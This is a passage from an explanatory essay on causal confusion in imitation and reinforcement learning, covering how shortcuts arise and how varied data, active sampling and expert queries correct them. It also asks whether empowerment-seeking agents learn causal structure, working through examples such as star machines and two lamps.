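Each loss on machine 1 should multiply the odds that it is the better machine by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The deluded model also multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or nine, because the expert is nine times as likely to play machine 1 if it is the better one. Together these multiply the odds by six, so each loss raises the probability the model assigns to machine 1 being better.

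Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar game with more than two machines. In one run, a model that treated its own choices as evidence played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. In three runs, a model that treated its choices as interventions had mostly settled on the best machine by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but they follow the pattern the calculation predicts.

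The braking policy makes the same mistake. In the recording, the brake being off is evidence that the expert has seen no pedestrian. When the policy drives, the brake is off because the policy hasn't pressed it, yet the policy still responds as if the road were probably clear. DAgger's expert judges the road directly, not by whether the policy has braked.

Ortega and colleagues say that a sequence model needs information about the causal structure before it can calculate the effect of an intervention and so correct the mistake. The structure matters because, if a host always hid the prize in whichever box the player chose, the choice really would determine where the prize was, and predicting the prize there would be correct. As in Spencer and colleagues' argument about cloning, the correction is unnecessary when the model's input includes everything the expert sees.

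### Breaking the correlation in the training data

Langosco and colleagues trained more CoinRun agents, this time putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents miss the coin much less often in the test, and a larger share helped more.

When the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels, an agent that runs to the end still touches roughly half of those coins by accident, so it loses only about 1% of its reward by ignoring the coin. Even this small loss changed what the agents learned. The reward and learning method were unchanged, so an inability to learn about the coin did not cause the original failure.

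The maze agents needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that heading for the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese when the region is small.

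Xing and colleagues trained a robot on one task from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B, and it inferred the task from the viewpoint. They broke this correlation without recording either task from the other viewpoint, by adding demonstrations of a task with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints. In a separate attempt, they used an image generator to show each original demonstration from the other viewpoint as well.

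| Training data | Success with viewpoint and instruction mismatched | Rating of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Two original sets | 20% | 0.6 |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 75% | 0 |
| With generated viewpoints | 55% | 0.15 |

The demonstrations with the third object never showed the robot doing task A from viewpoint B or task B from viewpoint A. A policy could still have fitted the data perfectly with the rule "from viewpoint A, do the third task if instructed to, and otherwise do task A". But the viewpoint alone no longer determined the task, so the policy had to use the instruction. It then generalised as the researchers wanted. The data made this more likely but did not guarantee it.

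Variety can also make a shortcut worse. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, so the images were more varied but each could still be matched to its task. A small vision-language-action model's success rate on mismatched tests fell to zero.

They also give a formula for the strength of such correlations. Suppose a dataset combines two sets of equal size that share no viewpoints or tasks, and viewpoint and task vary independently within each set. If C is the sum of the viewpoint and task entropies of both sets, in bits, the strength is 4/(C + 4). With one viewpoint and one task in each set, C is 0 and the strength is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the strength is one third.

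This measure overstates how much variety within the sets helps. The strength falls only because the formula divides by the total amount of variation. In both cases, the viewpoint still identifies with certainty which set a demonstration came from, and so which tasks are possible. Sharing some viewpoints or tasks between the sets, as with the third object, makes the viewpoint less informative. Still, in Xing and colleagues' simulations, widening the range of viewpoints within each set was enough to take three types of policy from total failure to some success on mismatched tests.

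### Making better use of rare examples

Data that break a correlation help only if the learner uses them. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier actions and rewards and can't try actions itself. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) kept the data the same and changed how often the learner saw each example.

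One of their tasks is a simple traffic game in which a tile flashes whenever the car in front has stopped. Stopping when the tile flashes is the right choice in 98% of the data. Agents that could see the tile took four times as many training steps to learn good driving as agents that couldn't, but the few counterexamples were eventually enough for them to learn it.

Gupta and colleagues then used active sampling, which picks the examples the learner seems most likely to learn from. They trained several Q-networks at once and drew examples more often when the networks' estimates of an action's value differed. Agents trained this way learned about as fast with the tile as ordinary agents did without it.

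The data for a maze task contained 6,000 episodes with the goal in the corner and 200 with the goal in a random place. Active sampling matched the best performance of ordinary sampling in half as many training steps, though both ended at similar levels. In the racing game Enduro, with the previous action shown on the screen, active sampling raised the highest reward by about 40%. It also did better with 70% of the data than ordinary sampling did with all of it.

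Gupta and colleagues suggest that causal confusion may come mainly from how training adjusts the network. Their results are good evidence that the learner contributes to the problem, since the same data produced different policies. But every dataset in these experiments contained counterexamples. The original CoinRun levels contained none, so no sampling method could have helped in that case.

Available correlates also don't seem to cause trouble in every case. Gupta and colleagues added the previous action to the screen in 20 Atari games and saw this kind of confusion in only a few. They chose Enduro from those few.

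### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, that a learner does not have to act during training to discover a new causal relationship later. One that had only copied others could do so, provided that it was allowed to act once training was over.

Lampinen and colleagues trained an imitator by ordinary behavioural cloning on records of an expert's episodes. In their main task, each episode has a new causal graph linking five variables, A to E. The expert first sets each variable in turn and watches how the others respond. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and uses what it found to choose which variable to set.

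In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the tests the strongest influence on E ran through D. The imitator ran its own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's better than four simpler rules did, including two based on correlations.

Another version had ten variables and a cue that marked five of them as relevant. The imitator learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

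The imitator had learned a procedure for discovering causes, which is more useful in a new situation than a fixed set of causal facts. But although it learned passively, its training data included many interventions by the expert, which ordinary observational data would lack.

The expert also chose its final action using only information that had appeared in the record during the experiments, so the imitator could collect the same information by repeating them. This result doesn't conflict with that of Ortega and colleagues, whose expert knew where the prize was without having to look. An imitator can't recover that knowledge by copying the expert's choice.

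Explanations in words can partly substitute for varied data, because they can identify the feature that matters even when it never varies separately from its correlates. Lampinen and colleagues report that agents trained with natural-language explanations could generalise correctly from data in which the relevant features were otherwise perfectly confounded. They also found that a language model trained only to predict text could apply an experimental strategy to new cases after seeing a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning.

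### False beliefs that actions never test

An agent that is free to act may have no reason to try the action that would correct its mistaken belief. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe that the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun rises after each ritual, as they expect.

Halpern and colleagues give the tribe a payoff of 9 for a day with the ritual and a sunrise. The members expect 0 if they skip the ritual, so they never do. If they skipped it once, they would see the sun rise anyway and stop believing that the ritual causes the sunrise. Because they never skip it, they can hold this false belief forever, even though they intervene on the world every day. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the agent's action is the best one given its beliefs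 and the results never change those beliefs.

In another of their examples, a colonial governor in India discovers his mistake by acting on it. He offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting the cobra population to fall. People breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the population rises. The governor expected a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but he gets −5. His beliefs can't explain the result, so he revises them and withdraws the bounty. He was no more careful than the tribe, but he happened to hold a false belief that led him to take an action whose result contradicted it.

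Curiosity doesn't necessarily help the tribe. Halpern and colleagues' agents value information, but someone who is certain about the sun expects to learn nothing by skipping the ritual. Halpern and colleagues also consider agents who suspect they may have overlooked something and give some value to being surprised. An agent might also try the neglected action if it has a motive for exploring, such as empowerment, that doesn't depend on its present beliefs about reward.

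Trying every action isn't always enough either. Suppose an agent is sure that one of two levers pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, but both actually pay out 50%. It pulls the right-hand lever for a while, sees it pay half the time and concludes that the left-hand lever must be the better one. It then pulls that one, sees the same result and changes its mind again. Halpern and colleagues prove that it will keep switching forever, because the truth isn't among the possibilities it considers.

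Watkins and Dayan's proof for Q-learning requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. This avoids the tribe's problem, because a tribe that did the same would sometimes skip the ritual. But a Q-learner that met this condition in the original CoinRun levels still would not have learned to look for the coin elsewhere, because none of its actions could move the coin.

### The condition that matters

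Even an ideal learner has to guess between the cause and a particular correlate unless the training data contain cases in which relying on that correlate gives the wrong answer, or other information that separates the two. In principle, it does not matter whether those cases come from the learner's own actions, an expert's answers to questions or a designer moving coins.

Even when the data contain such information, the learner may be slow to use it, as Gupta and colleagues found. A researcher can separate the two problems by giving the same learner a few examples that break the correlation. If the shortcut disappears, the problem was in the data. If it persists, the researcher can give those examples more weight to test whether the learner can use them at all.

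The condition also applies to each correlation separately. A GAIL imitator can learn by acting that it shouldn't just repeat its last action, and still depend on a speed flag that has never been wrong. Robust competence in general is therefore hard to promise, because someone has to foresee which correlations will break, or the learner has to encounter the breaks itself.

The CoinRun agents and Xing and colleagues' robot stopped relying on their shortcuts without being given a causal graph, which suggests that shortcuts are not a fixed limit of learners without a built-in causal model. But the people who moved the coins and added the third object already knew which correlation was misleading, so they supplied some of the causal knowledge. DAgger requires less such knowledge from its designers because the policy's own errors reveal where the data are lacking, but it still requires an expert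 who knows what to do when the car is heading for a pedestrian.

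## Whether agents that maximise their own control would learn causal structure

Designers would have fewer misleading correlations to spot if an agent had its own reason to learn what depends on what, and a drive for control might provide one. An agent with this drive earns reward for how much its actions can influence what it later observes, rather than for scoring points, so it has a motive to pull levers and turn dials even when doing so achieves nothing useful. Yiu and colleagues claim that seeking control would also teach the agent the causal structure of its world.

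### How to measure control

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), wanted a measure of control that would suit any agent, so that nobody had to design a new reward for every task. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information an agent's actions can carry about its later observations:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Here A is the action, O is the later observation and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. H(O) is the uncertainty about the observation before the action is known, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The difference, I(A; O), is the mutual information. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) explains that in the original version, A is a sequence of actions chosen in advance and O is the observation that follows the last of them. Later versions let the agent react to what it sees along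 the way.

Yiu and colleagues compare a dimmer dial with a light switch and with a dial that works like a wheel of fortune. Suppose the dimmer has four positions, each with its own brightness. If someone uses them equally often, the uncertainty about the brightness is 2 bits, and knowing the position removes all of it. The table adds a dial that gives the chosen brightness 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, and a dial that gives the same brightness in every position.

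| Device | Uncertainty before (bits) | Uncertainty once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable four-position dial | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reliable switch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four-position dial, right 70% of the time | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Dial with random results | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dial that always gives the same brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To maximise its empowerment, an agent needs outcomes that are both varied and predictable. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, that when every action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

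Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so someone who leaves the reliable dial at its lowest setting all year still has 2 bits, while someone who can't see the lamp has none. Empowerment also depends on where the agent is. On an open floor of square tiles, a robot that can step in four directions or stay put can reach five tiles with one action, which gives it log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. At the end of a corridor it can reach only two tiles, which gives it 1 bit, so a robot that seeks empowerment will leave the corridor.

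Empowerment counts only information that flows from the agent's actions to its observations. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) ensures this by letting an independent random source choose the actions. If the agent's sensors then carry information about that source, it must have come through the actions. In Cheryl's diary, whether she ate a banana carries about 0.19 bits of information about whether she got a migraine, because her potassium level affected both. If a coin flip had decided whether she ate one, the figure would be zero. Empowerment uses the coin-flip figure, so it is already a causal quantity. But it covers only the effects of the agent's own actions, not how the things it affects are related to one another.

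### The claim that control and causal accuracy bring each other about

Yiu and colleagues claim that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model, though perhaps only an implicit one. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, a member of the group, had already proposed the link in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024), and a workshop paper, *Empowerment and Causal Learning*, presents it as a hypothesis.

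The argument starts from Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if an intervention that changes X would change Y. An agent has found such a relation when varying its actions produces matching variation in an outcome. It can do this without comparing every possible causal graph, which soon becomes impractical, since five variables already allow 29,281 graphs without cycles. Seeking empowerment also avoids a weakness of curiosity. An agent rewarded for novelty can spend all its time watching television static, which is always new, but an empowerment-seeking agent gets no reward from static because its actions don't affect it.

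Yiu and colleagues also cite evidence from infants. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months varied their kicks and watched what happened. In similar experiments, babies kept acting even when they gave the result only a brief glance, as if to check that the action still worked. A more recent study found that babies alternated between kicking and lying still, which gave them less movement to enjoy but showed them what their kicks did.

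When two-year-olds see a hand push a toy car into a block and a light then comes on, they will push the car themselves to turn on the light. If the car moves on its own, they expect the light and look towards it, but don't push the car. Children start to act on such correlations at about four. This supports the idea that causal learning begins with actions, although the two-year-olds learned from someone else's action rather than from their own control.

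### Does a better causal model give an agent more control?

Knowing how an action's effect depends on its context can increase an agent's empowerment. Suppose a lever on a heat pump blows warm air when it is up and cold air when it is down, but a selector in the cellar reverses this half the time. Someone who doesn't know about the selector gets warm air half the time with the lever in either position, so the lever gives them 0 bits of empowerment. Someone who can see the selector and knows what it does can choose warm or cold air, which is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues report the general result that knowing the context of an action never lowers average empowerment and can raise it from zero.

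But the word "necessarily" is too strong. A pedestrian who believes that a button at a crossing changes the lights estimates that it gives them 1 bit of control. If the button isn't connected, learning the truth lowers that estimate to 0, but their actual control was always 0. Salge and colleagues also distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its estimate, which a poor world model can distort.

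On some definitions, learning can't change empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of the connection between a body and its environment, regardless of the controller. A novice and a concert pianist with equally nimble fingers would then have the same empowerment at a piano. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this potential empowerment from effective empowerment, the information that a particular way of choosing actions actually transmits. Practice increases the pianist's effective empowerment. The first part of the claim is most plausible if it means that causal knowledge often helps an agent use more of the control it could have.

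### Does seeking control improve the model?

An agent can gain control without learning anything about causes, as do the robot that leaves the corridor and someone who replaces a switch with a dimmer. Yiu and colleagues accept that an agent can gain control either by fitting its mind to the world, which they compare to science, or by changing the world to suit its purposes, which they compare to engineering. They argue that the first route, building a better causal model, is by far the more effective, but this may vary from one environment to another.

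Salge and colleagues add that empowerment identifies good places to be once an agent knows how its surroundings work locally, but isn't designed to make the agent explore. An agent that has high empowerment but knows little about its environment has no reason to learn more, whereas a curious agent would. An agent that calculates its empowerment from its own beliefs could be as content as the tribe that never skips its ritual, since it would already believe it controls the sunrise. An agent rewarded for the actual effects of its varied actions would discover the mistake.

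Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't yet support their claim. The standard theory of causal graphs treats interventions as coming from outside the model, so it doesn't explain how a learner's model leads it to choose one experiment over another. Reinforcement learning explains how agents choose actions, but they say it typically has no formal mechanism for building causal models from those actions. They call for a formal link between the two.

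### The star machines

To test whether people are sensitive to empowerment, Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three imaginary machines for making stars. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot, and a narrator dropped three stars into each:

- The first machine always produced the same size of star.
- The second produced a large star from the large slot, a medium one from the medium slot and a small one from the small slot.
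- The third produced sizes at random.

The researchers then added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star. 46.25% of children and 80.83% of adults correctly chose the new slot on the second machine, compared with the one third expected from guessing. When participants had to make hats of different sizes, children chose suitable slots 56% of the time and adults 87%. Most participants in both groups could also make a bright light bulb, so they had applied what they learned about size to brightness.

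In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults operated two machines themselves. On one, the slot controlled the star's size while its brightness varied at random. On the other, the slot controlled brightness while size varied at random. When asked for an extra-large star, 45.5% of children and 63.3% of adults chose the right slot out of eight. They had learned which feature they could control and ignored one that varied just as much.

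These studies show that people notice controllable variation and can use it to produce something new, but they don't test whether wanting control makes anyone a better causal learner. In the first study everyone watched the same kind of demonstration, and in the second everyone used 18 stars, so the researchers could compare outputs but not the effect of a stronger or weaker desire for control. A person with no interest in control for its own sake would also choose the second machine when asked for an extra-small star, because only that machine was likely to make one reliably.

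The study came closest to testing the drive itself when participants chose which machine they would keep. For work, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the second machine. For play, 59% of adults chose it, but the children divided almost evenly among the three. If children sought empowerment for its own sake, one would expect to see it in play. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, which would make the random machine attractive.

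Control also doesn't readily explain why children chose the first machine for work more often than the random one (31% to 20%). The choice of slot in the first machine made no difference to the star, so it gave participants 0 bits of control, the same as the random machine. But it was predictable, and the children may have liked knowing what they would get even though they couldn't control it.

The machines also had a very simple causal structure: slots affected stars, but a star's size never affected its brightness, and no hidden factor affected both. Participants could do well by learning what each action produced, so the task did not require causal understanding in the most demanding sense.

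### Ignoring what has no bearing on control

There is better evidence that a drive for control can teach an agent which features to ignore. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies agents that learn a set of skills, each a separate policy. A second network, the discriminator, predicts which skill the agent used from where it started and where it was later. Both do well when different skills lead to reliably different places, so training them increases empowerment.

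The discriminator has to summarise the two states it receives. The forward representation summarises the starting state by what the agent can do from there, and the backward representation summarises the later state by how the agent could have reached it. Suppose an agent always takes the same route to a door that is sometimes open and sometimes locked. The backward representation is the same in both cases, but the forward one differs because the agent has more options when the door is open.

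Bastankhah and colleagues divide the features of the environment into three groups. A sailing robot's position, for example, is controllable. The wind is uncontrollable but relevant, since it changes what the robot's actions do. Let's assume the pattern of the clouds is uncontrollable and irrelevant. They prove that at least one way of maximising empowerment uses only skills that ignore irrelevant features. The clouds hold no information about which skill the robot used, and reacting to them doesn't let the robot reach a wider range of places.

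The robot could also maximise empowerment with skills that react needlessly to the clouds. To rule this out, the proof assumes that the policy depends on the state no more than it has to and that the representations store no more than they need, so both leave out the clouds. The experiments added random noise to the observations in a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a kitchen seen through a camera. The networks largely ignored the noise without any special pressure to keep the policies or representations minimal. The representations varied at least about 1,000 times as much with the real features as with the noise, and agents that learned tasks from these representations earned more reward than agents that learned from the noisy observations.

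With one more assumption, Bastankhah and colleagues extend their results to irrelevant features that depend on relevant ones, which covers some spurious correlates. If a flag on the shore moves with the wind, for example, the robot can ignore the flag and respond to the wind. But they assume that the agent observes everything. A robot that could see the flag but couldn't feel the wind would do well to steer by the flag, and would go wrong if somebody pinned the flag down.

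The brake light differs from the random noise in the experiments, which no action could change. A driver's braking switches the light on, so it is controllable, and the theorem gives an agent no reason to ignore it. The same is true of the opponent's paddle in Pong, which follows a ball that the agent helps to steer. An agent that values its influence on the world would keep track of both correlates.

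Bastankhah and colleagues prove that in some environments even the two representations together miss features that matter for control. They can guarantee that the backward representation keeps all of these features if the relevant part of the environment is deterministic and any two of its states are reachable from some common starting point in the same fixed number of steps. Even then, knowing which features matter does not establish how they affect one another. Bastankhah and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the representations are enough to recover the full causal structure.

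### A causal learner with a drive for control

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain Through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, combine empowerment with an explicit causal model. Their agent first learns to predict the next state from its action and all the current variables. It then learns a causal mask, a grid of ones and zeros that records which variables and actions affect each variable at the next step. Next, it explores, uses the new data to correct the mask and explores again. It then uses the improved model to plan for particular tasks.

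The agent can find the mask in two ways. It can test whether one variable still helps to predict another once it knows the rest, or it can pay a penalty for every arrow it includes, so that only useful ones survive. Cao and colleagues compared their agent with earlier agents that used the same two methods without the drive for control. These are the results for the hardest of three simulated chemistry environments, where the researchers knew the true graph:

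| Method for finding the mask | True arrows found: without → with | Reported arrows that were real: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Independence tests | 92% → 97% | 97% → 96% |
| Penalty for each arrow | 79% → 90% | 92% → 97% |

In the two easier environments, the agents with independence tests were almost perfect either way. The improvement in the hard one suggests that the new way of exploring produced more informative data. But the agent had a place to store a causal graph and a procedure for finding one before it sought any control, so the experiment can't show that a drive for control would lead an agent to build a causal model it wasn't designed to build. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later method that also finds causal relations in a separate phase, then uses them to guide the policy.

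The exploration was also only partly a search for control. Cao and colleagues compare the agent's model with and without the causal mask, and define the agent's objective as the difference in empowerment between the two versions. In practice they simplify this further, and the agent looks for actions where the two versions' predictions differ most. This is a sensible way to find out which version is right, and it resembles how de Haan and colleagues asked their expert about the states where candidate policies disagreed. The better graphs may therefore come more from testing disagreements than from seeking control.

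Ji and colleagues come closer to testing the drive on its own. Their agents learn skills, estimate how many distinct skills they could carry out from each state, and learn to reach states where that number is high. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. They had no built-in causal graph. Their behaviour shows that they had learned some useful effects of their actions, but an agent can learn to put up walls at dusk without representing how walls, enemies and its own survival are related.

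### An illustration with two lamps

An invented example makes it possible to say when a drive for control would reward such knowledge. A room has two lamps, X and Y, each with four levels of brightness, and a dial with four positions. Turning the dial to 3 sets both lamps to 3, and so on. There are two possible explanations:

- **X drives Y.** The dial controls only lamp X, and a light sensor makes lamp Y copy it.
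- **The dial drives both.** A separate wire runs from the dial to each lamp.

With only the dial, the agent can produce four outcomes under either explanation, so its empowerment is 2 bits. It can predict the result of everything it can do without knowing which explanation is true. The agent in Richens and colleagues' two-variable example could likewise reach every goal without knowing which variable caused the other.

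Now suppose the agent also gets a knob that sets one lamp directly and cuts it off from its usual cause.

| Controls | X drives Y | The dial drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Dial only | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits |
| Dial and a knob for X | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 16 outcomes, 4 bits |
| Dial and a knob for Y | 16 outcomes, 4 bits | 16 outcomes, 4 bits |

If the agent has a knob that sets X, the causal structure affects which combinations it can produce. If X drives Y, setting X to 1 also sets Y to 1, so the lamps still always match. If the dial drives both, the agent can set X to 1 with the knob and Y to 3 with the dial, and all 16 combinations become possible. If an agent learned to use them, an observer could tell from what it had learned that X does not drive Y.

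A knob for Y increases the agent's control just as much, but the increase is the same under both explanations. The agent also couldn't use the knob to tell which explanation is true, because changing Y has no effect on X in either case. So an agent can gain a great deal of control without learning the causal structure. The second part of Yiu and colleagues' claim holds in the middle row of the table and fails in the other two.

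Even in the middle row, an agent with this drive corrects some mistakes more readily than others. Suppose it wrongly believes that the dial drives both lamps. It then expects the knob for X to give it 4 bits, but when it tries to set the lamps to different levels, it fails and learns the truth. If it instead wrongly believes that X drives Y, it expects no benefit from the knob, so it may never touch it or discover the other 12 outcomes. An agent that thought the two explanations equally likely would expect 3 bits on average with the knob and 2 without, which would be a reason to try it.

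Yiu and colleagues could reply that few real environments resemble a room with a single dial. A child can cover one lamp with a blanket, unplug it or carry it into another room, and each of these actions separates things that usually go together. This is a good reply for objects within reach, but it works less well for their own example of the moon and the tides, since nobody can move the moon. A sailor who knows when the tide will turn can better control where the boat goes, but a tide table is as useful for this purpose as knowing what causes the tides.

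### Designing environments for such agents

An environment rewards an agent for learning that one thing causes another if the agent can act on the supposed cause separately and reach new outcomes by doing so. Tools, detachable parts and switches for individual components all help. So do hidden conditions that change what an action does, like the selector in the cellar, if the agent can find some sign of them. Adding more objects won't help if every available action still moves them together.

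A shortcut will probably survive where no action can separate the correlate from the cause, as in the original CoinRun levels. If the agent could carry the coin, it could leave the coin in one place and move to another, and a drive for control would give it a reason to do so. It still wouldn't learn that the designers cared about the coin, because empowerment contains no information about an outside reward. Salge and colleagues also warn that such an agent won't seek a goal that offers it little control.

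What an agent learns also depends on which outcomes the designer counts. Ji and colleagues point out that an agent can earn high empowerment by disturbing things that are controllable but meaningless. In Crafter they counted only what the agent was carrying, because an agent that valued control over its own health might learn skills for making itself ill. Such a restriction can remove the incentive to learn about causes. If only lamp Y counted in the illustration, the dial and the knob for X would together give 2 bits under both explanations, and the agent would gain nothing by finding out which was true. An agent that valued control over its inventory might also collect more keys than it could ever use, as the maze agent did, because carrying five keys is a different outcome from carrying four.

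Before training, a designer who suspects a particular shortcut could draw the two rival causal graphs and estimate the agent's empowerment under each, as in the table of lamps. If the estimates are the same, the drive gives the agent no reason to learn which graph is correct, and the designer will have to add an action or vary the environment from outside. If they differ, the designer should still check that the agent has a reason to try the action that would reveal the correct graph.

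After training, the designer could set the supposed cause from outside and see whether the agent adapts. In the room with two lamps, the designer could disconnect lamp X and offer the agent a choice between the dial and a weaker switch that always works lamp Y. The agent should choose the switch if X drives Y and the dial if the dial drives both. It has to choose before trying either control in the new conditions, because otherwise it could find the better one by trial and error. Training a second agent in the same room without the knob for X would show whether the opportunity for more control affected what the first agent learned.
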